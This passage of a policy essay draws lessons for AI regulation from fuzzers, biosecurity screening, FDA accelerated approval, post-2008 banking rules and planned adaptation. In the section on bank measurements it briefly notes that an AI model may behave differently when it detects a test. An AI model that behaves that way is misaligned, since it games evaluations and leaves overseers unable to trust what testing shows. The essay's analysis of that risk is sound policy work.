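In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that software security has already survived a similar change. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it fails, and a symbolic execution engine works out which inputs lead to which parts of the program. These tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and attackers could download them freely. Defenders still gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had fuller access to the systems being tested.

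But the defenders' advantage took time to appear. When worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) first spread across the internet, they caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers were well ahead for a while and that government action could plausibly have reduced the harm. They don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth either.

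The comparison is imperfect. A fuzzer mostly finds crashes, which a skilled person then has to turn into an attack. Mythos Preview can also write the attack, so AI probably saves attackers more work than fuzzers did. But Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview before the public did, a head start that defenders didn't have with fuzzers. The history gives some reason to expect defenders to recover, but it doesn't show how long that will take, and hospitals depend on networked computers far more than they did when the first worms spread.

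### Defences against biological attack

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same approach to biological weapons. They accept that AI may make information easier to get, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They propose three measures that would work equally well against an attacker who had never used AI: better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps in these controls.

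Companies that screen DNA orders check both the sequence and the customer. Screening is an avoidance measure, and it depends on nearly every supplier taking part, because a customer refused by one supplier can try another. American policy on screening has been unsettled. Under a 2024 federal framework, researchers with government funding were to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan called for an enforced screening requirement.

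Disease surveillance and stockpiles of vaccines, drugs and protective equipment limit the damage once an attack has begun. Surveillance is valuable mainly because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days earlier leaves an eighth as many cases. A stockpile helps only against diseases that somebody foresaw, so a country also needs to be able to develop new vaccines quickly. Manufacturers can redesign mRNA vaccines quickly, but in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

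The effects of these defences are hard to measure. Security teams can at least count patches, but biological attacks are so rare that a few years without one provide very little evidence about whether screening works.

### Harms that nobody can absorb

Remedies work only if people and institutions survive to carry them out. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some harms may become permanent if left unchecked even briefly. Protection against a catastrophe of that kind depends entirely on avoidance and defence, which must stop every attempt. If 100 attackers each have an independent 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Defences that halve each attacker's chance would halve the expected loss from ordinary crime, but they would reduce the risk of catastrophe only to 39%.

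Governments also neglect resilience even where they agree it would help. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government has a poor record here, and they blame decades of accumulating veto points and procedures. Restrictions on AI companies are more tempting because a president can impose them alone and the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

They answer that the country should repair its ordinary policymaking because it will need it for every later technology too, while a single breakthrough that makes training cheap could undo the restrictions. This is a good reason to want a more capable government, but not a plan for getting one. Anyone who expects the government to stay as it is should compare restrictions with the resilience it is likely to fund, which is much less than the four kinds of policy on the list.

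### Using a delay

Restricting access and building resilience can support each other, and Project Glasswing did both. Anthropic kept the model from the public so that defenders could use it first. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release to all frontier developers because it gives society time to adapt. That time is limited, since Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

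Investment in patching makes a short delay more useful and reduces the need for a long one, because defenders can fix more systems in the same time. Suppose organisations repair 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. After a six-month delay, 53% of the original systems would still be vulnerable when attackers get the model. If public money for patching raised the monthly rate to 30%, only 12% would be. A second six months would protect another 25% of the original systems at the slower rate, but only about 10% at the faster one.

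A delay also keeps the model from defenders who are not on the list. Glasswing included about 200 organisations after its expansion, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In October, Anthropic let security teams, infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers apply for access, according to CNA. A small hospital with no security team is unlikely to apply, so its suppliers or a public agency would have to use the delay on its behalf.

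## What does conditional drug approval teach?

Drug regulators have more than thirty years' experience of approving products before the evidence is complete. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let some medicines go on sale before anyone has shown that they help patients, on condition that the manufacturer then runs a trial to find out whether they do. Researchers have followed these drugs closely, so there is a good record of how often companies run the trials and what the FDA does when they don't.

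### How accelerated approval works

To get ordinary approval, a manufacturer usually has to show that patients who take its drug live longer, or feel or function better. With a slow disease this can take many years. Accelerated approval lets the manufacturer sell the drug while it is still finding out:

1. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and the drug must offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments.
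2. The manufacturer tests the drug against a surrogate endpoint. This is a measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is not itself a benefit to the patient but is reasonably likely to predict one.
3. The FDA approves the drug, and doctors can prescribe it.
4. The manufacturer runs a confirmatory trial, on a timetable agreed with the FDA, to check that the predicted benefit is real.
5. If it is, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it isn't, the FDA may withdraw the approval, or the manufacturer may give it up.

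The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) notes in a 2022 review, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, that drugs given accelerated approval must still meet the FDA's usual standards for safety and efficacy. Only the kind of evidence that counts towards efficacy is different. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, estimate that accelerated approval saves about three years.

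Under the European Union's version, which dates from 2006, a conditional authorisation lasts one year. To renew it, the manufacturer must apply six months before it expires and report on the studies it is still required to complete, according to PPRI's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a summary from a network of drug-pricing authorities. The European Medicines Agency's review of the scheme's first ten years, also titled *Conditional marketing authorisation*, lists four conditions for getting one: the drug's benefits must outweigh its risks, the drug must meet an unmet medical need, the manufacturer must be likely to supply the missing data, and the benefit of having the drug immediately must outweigh the risk of not having those data yet.

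Some regulators wanted to go further. In *Adaptive licensing* (2012), a group led by Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency objected that ordinary licensing treats a drug as experimental one day and fully vetted the next, although knowledge about it builds gradually. Under adaptive licensing, the regulator would first approve a drug for a limited group of patients, then widen or narrow the licence at planned points as data arrived. In *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (2015), Eichler, Baird and colleagues denied that this meant deregulation. The expected benefits would still have to exceed the expected risks, but the regulator would accept more uncertainty about both at the start. They also wanted doctors to keep more closely to the approved group of patients, because doctors are almost completely free to prescribe a drug for other uses.

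### What happened to the drugs

The inspector general counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021, of which 104 still had incomplete trials. About two-thirds of those were on schedule, but 35 had at least one trial past its original deadline, in one case by nearly 12 years. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials. Manufacturers or the FDA had withdrawn 13% of all the approvals, half of them since January 2021.

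A completed trial may still leave open whether a drug helps patients live longer or improves their quality of life. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. The FDA had converted 29 of them to regular approval. Trials had shown either benefit for only 20 of the 46, so at least nine uses got regular approval without that evidence.

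This happened largely because the FDA often accepted a second surrogate as confirmation of the first. Liu and colleagues examined all 48 conversions among the approvals from 2013 to 2023. In 21 of them the FDA relied on progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse, and in seven it relied on tumour response. It converted one more despite a negative trial. In 30 of the 48, the regular approval was for a different use from the original, such as an earlier stage of treatment, which can leave the original question unanswered.

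Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over the period. Part of this improvement is probably an artefact, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to leave the market by the time of the study.

Tibau and colleagues covered a longer period and found similar results. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, by Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026), followed 26 cancer medicines until March 2025.

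| Study | Approvals | Fully approved | Withdrawn | Still conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: US cancer drugs, 2013–2017 | 46 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Tibau and colleagues: US cancer drugs, 1992–2022 | 166 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| EMA: all EU conditional authorisations, 2006–2016 | 30 | 37% | 7% | 57% |
| Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues: EU cancer drugs, 2017–2022 | 26 | 38% | 8% | 54% |

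More of the European drugs are still conditional partly because many had been on the market for less time. Their schedules were also long, so a drug can go unconfirmed for years without anyone missing a deadline. Nine of the 26 recent medicines had a final study due more than five years after authorisation, and of the 14 still conditional in March 2025, only four had passed their last due date.

The yearly expiry date has not made withdrawal routine in Europe either. In the first ten years, the authorities revoked or suspended no conditional authorisations, and the two withdrawals in the table were commercial decisions by manufacturers. *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* describes ataluren, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, which stayed on sale, at a price of over €200,000 a year, after later trials had failed to show that it worked. The European Commission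 refused to renew its authorisation in March 2025, more than ten years after first granting it.

Approving these drugs before full evidence was available may still have been right. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 179,000 patients on Medicare, which insures older Americans, gained a total of 76,164 years of life from cancer drugs they received before the FDA confirmed or withdrew them. The extra cost to Medicare was about $263,000 per year of life gained. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, and 17% of the patients received drugs for uses that the FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew. These estimates come from a model based on trial results, but they suggest that most of the benefit of early access comes from a few very successful drugs, which a regulator would struggle to identify beforehand.

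A more favourable study, *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that patients on most of the drugs it examined did better than patients on existing treatments. The study came largely from Genentech, which sells cancer drugs, and comparisons outside randomised trials can mislead if healthier patients get the newer drug.

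### Makena and Aduhelm

The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 to prevent premature births. American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Commissioner and Chief Scientist to Withdraw Approval of Makena* explains that the approval rested on an intermediate result that the agency thought likely to predict a real benefit. The confirmatory trial had begun in 2009, but its results came only in 2019 and showed no benefit. American women could get the drug without joining a trial, so the manufacturer had to recruit most participants abroad.

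The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022, according to The Hospitalist. *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reports that the FDA withdrew the drug in April 2023. The withdrawal took effect the same day the FDA decided. Of Makena's twelve years on the market, getting the evidence took about eight and acting on it took four.

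Aduhelm, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease, left the market without anyone learning whether it worked. The drug removes amyloid plaques, deposits in the brain that many researchers consider a cause of the disease, and the FDA accepted their removal as a surrogate for clinical benefit. According to NeurologyLive (2024), one of two large trials had met its main goal and the other had not. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 although its advisory committee had voted against it. Managed Healthcare Executive (2022) reported that sixteen months later, Biogen was still recruiting patients for the confirmatory trial and expected to finish in October 2026.

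In January 2024 Biogen (2024) announced that it would stop selling Aduhelm, end the trial, and move its resources to a newer Alzheimer's drug. According to Pharma Manufacturing's *Biogen discontinues controversial Aduhelm* (2024), the company denied that safety or efficacy was the reason and mentioned the time and money the trial would take. A requirement to produce evidence after release therefore depends on the company wanting to keep selling the product.

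Aduhelm was probably not typical. In a later review of 24 accelerated approvals, the HHS inspector general raised concerns about three, all of which the FDA had granted despite objections from its own reviewers or advisers. Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program* concluded that Aduhelm was generally an outlier.

### What Congress changed in 2022

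Before 2022 the FDA recommended that confirmatory trials be under way before approval, but Pink Sheet, a trade publication, notes that a recommendation has no legal force. Richard Pazdur, who ran the agency's cancer centre, was particularly worried about companies with little money that wanted to enter the market with one small study.

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that the confirmatory trial start before approval or within a set time afterwards. The law also requires manufacturers to report progress every six months and clarifies the withdrawal procedure, according to HCPLive. Medical Xpress (2024) quoted an FDA spokesperson as saying the agency could now withdraw drugs "more quickly". Few of the drugs approved since then have had time to complete the process, so the reform's effect on delays is still hard to judge.

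The record supports starting confirmatory trials early. Tibau and colleagues found that, among cancer drugs that eventually got regular approval, the median wait was 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was running at the time of accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it wasn't. The early start may not account for the whole difference, because companies with better drugs or more money may also start sooner. Makena's trial started early and still took a decade. Ideally, a trial should recruit most of its participants before the product goes on general sale, because recruiting is harder afterwards.

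An overdue trial is also a reason for some suspicion. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs shown to lengthen life took a median of 2.2 years to get regular approval, while the others took 3.7. A regulator could respond to a delay by narrowing the permitted use instead of waiting for a final result, but it has to do so while the approval is still conditional. Edward Cliff, who co-wrote the 2024 study, warns in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that the FDA gives up much of its leverage once it grants regular approval.

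The hardest part of conditional approval is ending it when the evidence fails. In the United States, a drug stays on sale until the FDA completes the case against it, so delay favours the manufacturer. If the approval lapsed unless the manufacturer produced the evidence, delay would hurt the manufacturer instead. Europe has roughly this rule, but officials have still renewed authorisations year after year, perhaps because withdrawal takes a drug away from people who believe it helps them. Regulators would find it easier to refuse renewal if they had agreed with the manufacturer beforehand which result would count as failure. Strictly enforcing such a rule would also sometimes remove a good drug because its trial was slow.

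### Would this work for AI?

Accelerated approval relaxes a precautionary system without replacing it. Nobody may sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's permission, and the FDA can demand a confirmatory trial because it can refuse that permission. Most AI developers need no permission to release a model. Applying accelerated approval to AI would therefore require some form of licence, which most advocates of waiting for evidence oppose. Even with the FDA's power to refuse permission, trials were overdue in a third of the unfinished cases, so a regulator with less power should expect more delay.

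The tests that developers run before releasing a model resemble surrogate endpoints. Refusing dangerous requests in a test doesn't show that a model is safe in use, just as shrinking a tumour doesn't show that a drug prolongs life. But a confirmatory drug trial tests a specified use, measures an outcome that doctors can count and usually has a comparison group. A general-purpose model has no specified use, so nearly everything people do with it is off-label. A comparison group is also hard to find because a model can affect people who never use it, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

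Some rare harms are easier to rule out for a chatbot than for a drug, because a chatbot can have far more conversations than a trial has patients. If none of n patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The main trials behind the accelerated approvals that Tibau and colleagues studied had a median of 143 patients, so a trial of that size could rule out only harms that affect more than about 2% of patients. A chatbot can have 300 million conversations within weeks. If none of them led to a particular harm, the rate would be below about one in 100 million. This bound assumes that the developer would notice every case and that each conversation carries the same independent risk. These assumptions are reasonable for some kinds of bad advice but fail for a planned attack, because an attacker can hide the result and keep trying until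 something works.

Recalling an AI model is easier than recalling a drug if the model runs only on its developer's servers, and impossible if its weights are public. The risks also fall on different people. A patient with advanced cancer may reasonably accept an unproven drug, and most of the danger is to that patient, but an AI agent can expose the bank records of people who never accepted the risk.

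Conditional approval would work best for AI products that do one job. Suppose a company wants to sell an agent that processes insurance claims. A regulator could let it handle a few thousand claims a month while auditors checked a random sample, and allow more only if the company showed by an agreed date that wrongful refusals were below an agreed rate. If the company missed the date, the regulator would lower the limit. This is close to adaptive licensing, and the regulator would not need to estimate how dangerous AI is in general.

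### Medical software that changes after approval

The FDA already applies a rule of this kind to AI in medical devices. Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device needs another FDA review. This works badly for software that the manufacturer wants to retrain regularly on new data. So the 2022 law that reformed accelerated approval also gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer sets out future changes in advance.

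Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan should describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. A change outside the plan generally needs a new review.

A hypothetical program might look for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan could let the manufacturer retrain it for new scanners and release the new version only if it still detects at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The manufacturer could not use the plan to add tumour detection, because that would be a new use.

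A plan sets the test before anyone knows the result, as a trigger written into law does. But it mainly speeds up changes that the manufacturer wants to make. It does not by itself detect faults that the test scans miss, so the FDA still needs reports from hospitals. The manufacturer also runs the tests itself, and the plans lack a record comparable to accelerated approval's thirty years.

Even without a licensing system, AI developers could copy part of this by publishing, before each update, the tests the new version must pass and the scores that would stop its release. For the stroke program, doctors can establish which scans show a stroke. The developer of a general-purpose model would have to choose which of its many uses to retest, and for some of them people disagree about the correct answer.

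## What do the financial rules made after 2008 teach?

Drug regulators examine one product at a time, which mostly works because one company's medicine rarely makes another's dangerous. Before 2008, bank regulators also examined firms one at a time. Many banks looked sound on their own, but they relied on the same assets, lenders and insurers, and no regulator was responsible for the whole system.

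### How the risk stayed hidden

The banks' accounts left out some of their risk. A bank could set up a legally separate company to buy mortgage securities, which are bonds that pass on the payments from thousands of home loans. This way, the bank needed little capital (owners' money that absorbs losses) against these securities. The company borrowed for a few weeks or months at a time, often with the bank's promise to lend if others stopped. When investors stopped lending in August 2007, the banks bore many of the losses. Investment banks had a similar weakness because they borrowed overnight to hold assets they could not sell quickly.

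Credit default swaps tied these firms together. The seller of a swap collects a regular fee and pays the buyer if a particular bond defaults, much as an insurer would. In a hypothetical case, ten banks each own $10 billion of mortgage securities and insure them with the same seller, which has $20 billion in cash. Each bank's regulator sees a well-insured bank. If the securities lose 30% of their value and the seller has to cover the loss, it owes each bank $3 billion, or $30 billion in all. It can pay any six of the banks but not all ten, and only someone who can see all ten contracts would notice the problem.

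The insurance group AIG was in roughly this seller's position. Its Financial Products unit had sold about $440 billion of credit default swaps. Under many of the contracts, AIG had to hand over cash as security when the insured bonds fell in price or when rating agencies downgraded AIG itself. It could therefore run out of cash before any of the bonds defaulted. AIG had also lent securities in return for cash that the borrowers could ask for back, and it had put much of that cash into mortgage investments.

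Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to investigate the causes of the financial crisis. Insurance Journal reported the commission's finding that deregulation had barred state insurance regulators from overseeing AIG's swaps, although these resembled insurance. AIG's federal supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, which the commission considered weak. According to the commission, supervisors had recognised well before the crisis that swaps could concentrate risk but "reacted weakly".

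An August 2008 analysis, later quoted by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, listed six concerns about AIG, including its securities lending, its swap losses and the cash it would owe if it were downgraded. Rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

One member of the commission, Peter Wallison of AEI, dissented. He mainly blamed government policies promoting home ownership and found no evidence that swaps had contributed significantly to the crisis (quoted in PropertyCasualty360, 2011). He may be right about the crisis as a whole, but the swaps clearly damaged AIG. The GAO, Congress's audit office, describes them as a significant source of the company's cash problems.

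### What the crisis produced, and when

The quickest reform was the stress test. In February 2009 the government began estimating what a deeper recession would cost each of the 19 largest American banking groups over two years. In May it published the results for each bank and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion in capital. The Treasury had promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise from private investors.

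The Dodd-Frank Act followed in July 2010. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, in which the heads of the separate regulators look for risks to the whole system, and the Office of Financial Research, which collects data for them. The Act also required firms to report their swaps. Regulators from different countries agreed on higher capital requirements, known as Basel III.

| Measure | Decision | In operation | Time after September 2008 |
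|---|---|---|---|
| First stress tests | February 2009 | May 2009 | 8 months |
| Oversight council | July 2010 | October 2010 | 2 years |
| Reporting of most swaps | July 2010 | From late 2012 | 4 years |
| Reporting of swaps on a single borrower or security | July 2010 | November 2021 | 13 years |
| Basel III, main capital rules | December 2010; US rule July 2013 | Fully in force in the US in January 2019 | 10 years |
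| Basel III, final part | 2017 | US rules still pending in early December 2026 | Over 18 years |

The stress tests were quick because regulators already had authority over the banks and could demand their figures. Swap reporting took longer because it required new databases, common formats and rules from two agencies. A minority of AIG's swaps caused most of its losses. Each of these insured a particular mortgage-linked security, so they would probably belong to the group that firms did not have to report until 2021.

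Basel III also includes a capital buffer that changes with the economy. Regulators can require banks to hold extra capital worth up to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets while credit is growing fast, then release it in a downturn so that banks keep lending. This is adaptive regulation, but it depends on officials raising the buffer when banks are profitable and nothing has gone wrong. The Bank of England had raised its buffer to 1% before the pandemic and cut it to zero in March 2020. The Federal Reserve had left its buffer at zero throughout the expansion of the 2010s, so it had none to release.

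### Erosion or a ratchet?

Major financial laws usually pass only after a scandal or a crisis. The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* explains that the people who benefit from these laws are scattered and may not know they benefit, while most voters find the subject arcane. Legal scholars disagree about what happens to the laws afterwards.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, expects the post-2008 financial rules to erode. He argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) that a crisis briefly gives reformers enough public support to pass a law. Attention then fades, agencies implement the law half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and eventually the legislature cuts it back. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He thinks rules against systemic risk are especially vulnerable because tighter rules can reduce lending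 and jobs, so even those who usually represent investors may side with the banks.

Roberta Romano of Yale Law School worries about the opposite outcome, in which regulation mostly accumulates. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she argues that Congress legislates in a crisis, when it knows little about what has happened, and therefore adopts ready-made solutions that fit the problem badly. In her view, the laws inevitably have flaws because financial markets keep changing, yet American checks and balances make them hard to repeal.

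Her remedy is to make crisis laws expire after five or six years. According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018), Congress would include in each law the criteria for judging it, and a panel of independent experts would apply them when the law expired.

Dodd-Frank's timing supports Romano's point about ignorance. Congress passed the law six months before its commission reported on the causes of the crisis, and the commission's members disagreed about those causes. In slides summarising her later research, Romano (2024) reports that financial crises are associated with new legislation and that crisis laws differ significantly from other laws in regulatory impact. These findings support her account of when Congress acts, but a law can have a large impact without being a mistake.

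### The 2018 rollback and Silicon Valley Bank

Coffee and Romano make different predictions about the years after 2010. In May 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks automatically face stricter federal supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve eased requirements for many large banks below the very biggest in 2019 with a "tailoring" rule. Coffee (2018) wrote that stress testing may have been Dodd-Frank's most useful provision and that its rollback was predictable. But Congress took eight years to do this and left most of the Act in place, which fits Romano's view better.

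The banks affected by the changes included Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which had about $209 billion in assets. It had invested heavily in long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 94% of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, and that many belonged to technology companies backed by the same kind of investors. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more. Regulators closed it on 10 March.

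The Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review seven weeks later, overseen by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. It blamed SVB's managers first, and then supervisors who had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and failed to make it fix the ones they found. It also said that the tailoring rule and a less assertive approach to supervision had made the supervisors' job harder. RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the Federal Reserve's view that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made SVB more resilient.

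Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned another review from an outside firm, Starling. She presented its first findings in September 2026 without releasing the full report, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Starling concluded that supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022, a year before it failed. Some thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and it was unclear who had authority to decide. The review found that the 2018 changes had not caused the delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history", and she has criticised Starling's connections to the official in charge of the tailoring rule.

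Sources also disagree about what the Federal Reserve's inspector general found in 2023. The law firm Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023) says that his report blamed tailoring for weaker supervision only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. A letter to Bowman published by the Senate Banking Committee says that both 2023 reviews faulted the tailoring rule.

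The rollback probably mattered, but supervisors also had enough evidence to act under the weaker rules. This is a problem for evidence-triggered regulation, because a year's warning is of little use if officials wait for certainty and nothing obliges them to act. It is also discouraging that investigators who had the accounts and supervisory records of one failed bank still could not agree, more than three years later, on how much the rollback had contributed.

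Stress tests might not have caught SVB's problem either, because the Federal Reserve's main recession scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed low or falling interest rates. SVB's losses came from rising rates.

### Capital rules in 2026

The final part of Basel III is a more recent test of the two theories. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* dates the international framework to 2017 and the first American proposal to July 2023, four months after SVB failed. Barr's proposal would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 20%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Banks opposed it and persuaded congressional Republicans and dozens of Democrats to press the Federal Reserve to reconsider. The process continued into the Trump administration, which had different priorities.

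In March 2026 Bowman proposed cutting capital requirements instead. Federal Reserve staff estimated that the proposals would lower requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks and 7.8% for the smallest, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). Getlen's *The Newly Proposed Rules on Banks’ Capital Requirements* (2026) puts the cut for the largest banks at 2.4%. The Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise the rules on 1 December, as EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported.

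This is close to what Coffee predicted. A bank failure strengthened the case for stricter rules, but within three years regulators planned to reduce requirements instead. They also had a reason that Romano would recognise. They argued that some post-crisis requirements were too high for low-risk lending and had helped push mortgage business from banks to more lightly regulated firms. If they are right, the rules moved some risk to where bank regulators have less information about it, which was part of the problem in 2008.

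One proposal responds to SVB's failure by tightening the rules. Mondaq's *Agencies' Capital Proposals Seek To Reduce Regulatory Burden And Extend Capital Relief* explains that large regional banks would have to include in their capital most unrealised gains and losses on securities available for sale. The change would phase in over five years, taking full effect at least eight years after the failure. It would exclude securities that a bank says it will hold to maturity, which accounted for most of SVB's unrealised losses.

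The Federal Reserve changed its stress tests in September 2026. It will ask for public comments on the scenarios every year and, from 2028, average each bank's results over two years. The changes should roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without changing the total much, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Barr, who is still a governor, voted against them and said they would significantly weaken the test. Public scenarios let outsiders find mistakes in a test, but they also help banks prepare for it rather than for a crisis.

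On this evidence, both scholars are partly right. Statutes have proved hard to change, as Romano expects, but the agency rules that implement them have been much easier to weaken, as Coffee expects. A majority of the seven governors can reverse a capital rule. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that banks want Democratic governors to support the final version because they know a later majority could reverse it again.

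Romano's remedy would have been risky for Dodd-Frank. An expiry date five or six years after the law passed would have fallen in 2015 or 2016, when Republicans controlled both houses of Congress. Opponents could have ended the law by declining to renew it, whatever the expert panel concluded.

### What carries over to AI

AI products can share a hidden weakness, much as the banks did. Hundreds of hospitals, banks and utilities may each have a sensible plan for switching to another supplier if their AI model fails. But those plans could fail together if the suppliers' products run on the same model, or if the backup supplier can serve only a few of the organizations that need it. A regulator inspecting one hospital would approve its plan, just as each regulator in the invented example approves of its bank's insurance.

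Finding such dependencies requires data from many organisations, and swap reporting shows that a system for collecting that data can take a long time to set up. Governments that want this information during an AI emergency would have to start building the system well beforehand. This strengthens Casper and colleagues' case for adopting disclosure rules early, even if governments hold off on restrictions.

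Stress tests could be useful too, partly because people can support them without agreeing on how likely a disaster is. A government could ask hospitals and power companies to show how they would cope if a widely used model gave wrong answers for a day, or if attackers used AI to exploit hundreds of software flaws in a week. However, someone would have to choose the scenarios, and SVB shows how easily they could choose the wrong ones. The tests would also achieve little unless organisations had to fix the weaknesses found. In 2009, banks that fell short had to raise the missing capital, and the government had money ready if they couldn't.

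AI laws are likely to erode as well. After a scare passes, developers will still have strong reasons to want weaker rules, but most of the public will have lost interest. Fixed thresholds can also become outdated without any lobbying. The Federal Reserve is considering adjusting its dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes. New York's threshold of 10^26 computing operations may need revision sooner, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation.

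But the financial system had a rescuer that AI lacks. The Federal Reserve could lend to AIG overnight because AIG needed dollars, which a central bank can create. It later financed the purchase of the securities AIG had insured, and the banks that owned them agreed to cancel the swaps. The government eventually recovered more than it had put into AIG. In March 2023 it protected all of SVB's depositors over a weekend. No institution has a comparable power to retrieve stolen medical records or model weights, and money can compensate the victims of an AI-assisted attack without undoing their injuries.

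Bank regulators also have much better measurements than AI regulators. Capital and losses are both measured in dollars, so anyone who read SVB's published accounts could have compared its unrealised losses with its capital. Nobody has a comparable unit for how dangerous an AI model is, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Capital also absorbs losses whatever their cause, so regulators can require more of it without predicting the next crisis. The nearest equivalents in AI are general safeguards such as backups, spare staff and systems that can run without the model. Regulators can check whether a hospital has these, but they have nothing like a capital ratio for judging how much is enough.

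## Can triggers be written into law in advance?

For decades, American presidents have told agencies to review their old rules, with little result. Carter, Reagan, the elder Bush and Clinton all issued such orders, but only Bush's led to a public account of what the agencies did. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for programmes that had done better. In what they call planned adaptation, the government commits beforehand to re-examine a policy from scratch, and somebody makes a systematic effort to collect new facts for that re-examination.

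McCray and colleagues screened 32 federal initiatives and found only five that both collected evidence and changed rules in light of it. Six of the rejected initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some agencies changed rules without collecting evidence, while others collected evidence and left the rules alone, as NHTSA apparently did when it studied the effects of its past safety rules.

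Air pollution is the fullest example of the five. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research, an outside committee checks the summary, and policy officials then consider whether to change the limit. By 2010 the EPA had repeatedly missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. Still, the reviews tightened some limits and relaxed others. They also led the EPA, which first regulated airborne particles of all sizes, to set limits for those under 10 micrometres across and later for those under 2.5, because research had linked the smaller particles most strongly to illness.

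McCray and colleagues think a scheduled review helps produce the evidence it needs, since few people will pay for research on a question the government considers settled. But they found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted the idea. Officials worry that companies will resist a rule that may soon change, and that revising it will look like weakness. Where planned adaptation exists, somebody outside the agency, usually Congress, imposed it. A law that merely invites an agency to update its rules will therefore probably achieve little.

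By 2016 scholars were discussing planned adaptation for driverless cars and synthetic biology at a conference described in IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018). *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* makes adaptive regulation its default but treats extreme risks separately, with good reason. A five-year review works for soot because soot does measurable damage every year, whereas a catastrophe may leave nothing to review until it happens. The paper also warns of "reactive" risks, in which companies respond to a rule by getting round it, and recommends planning to cope with such harms as well as trying to prevent them.

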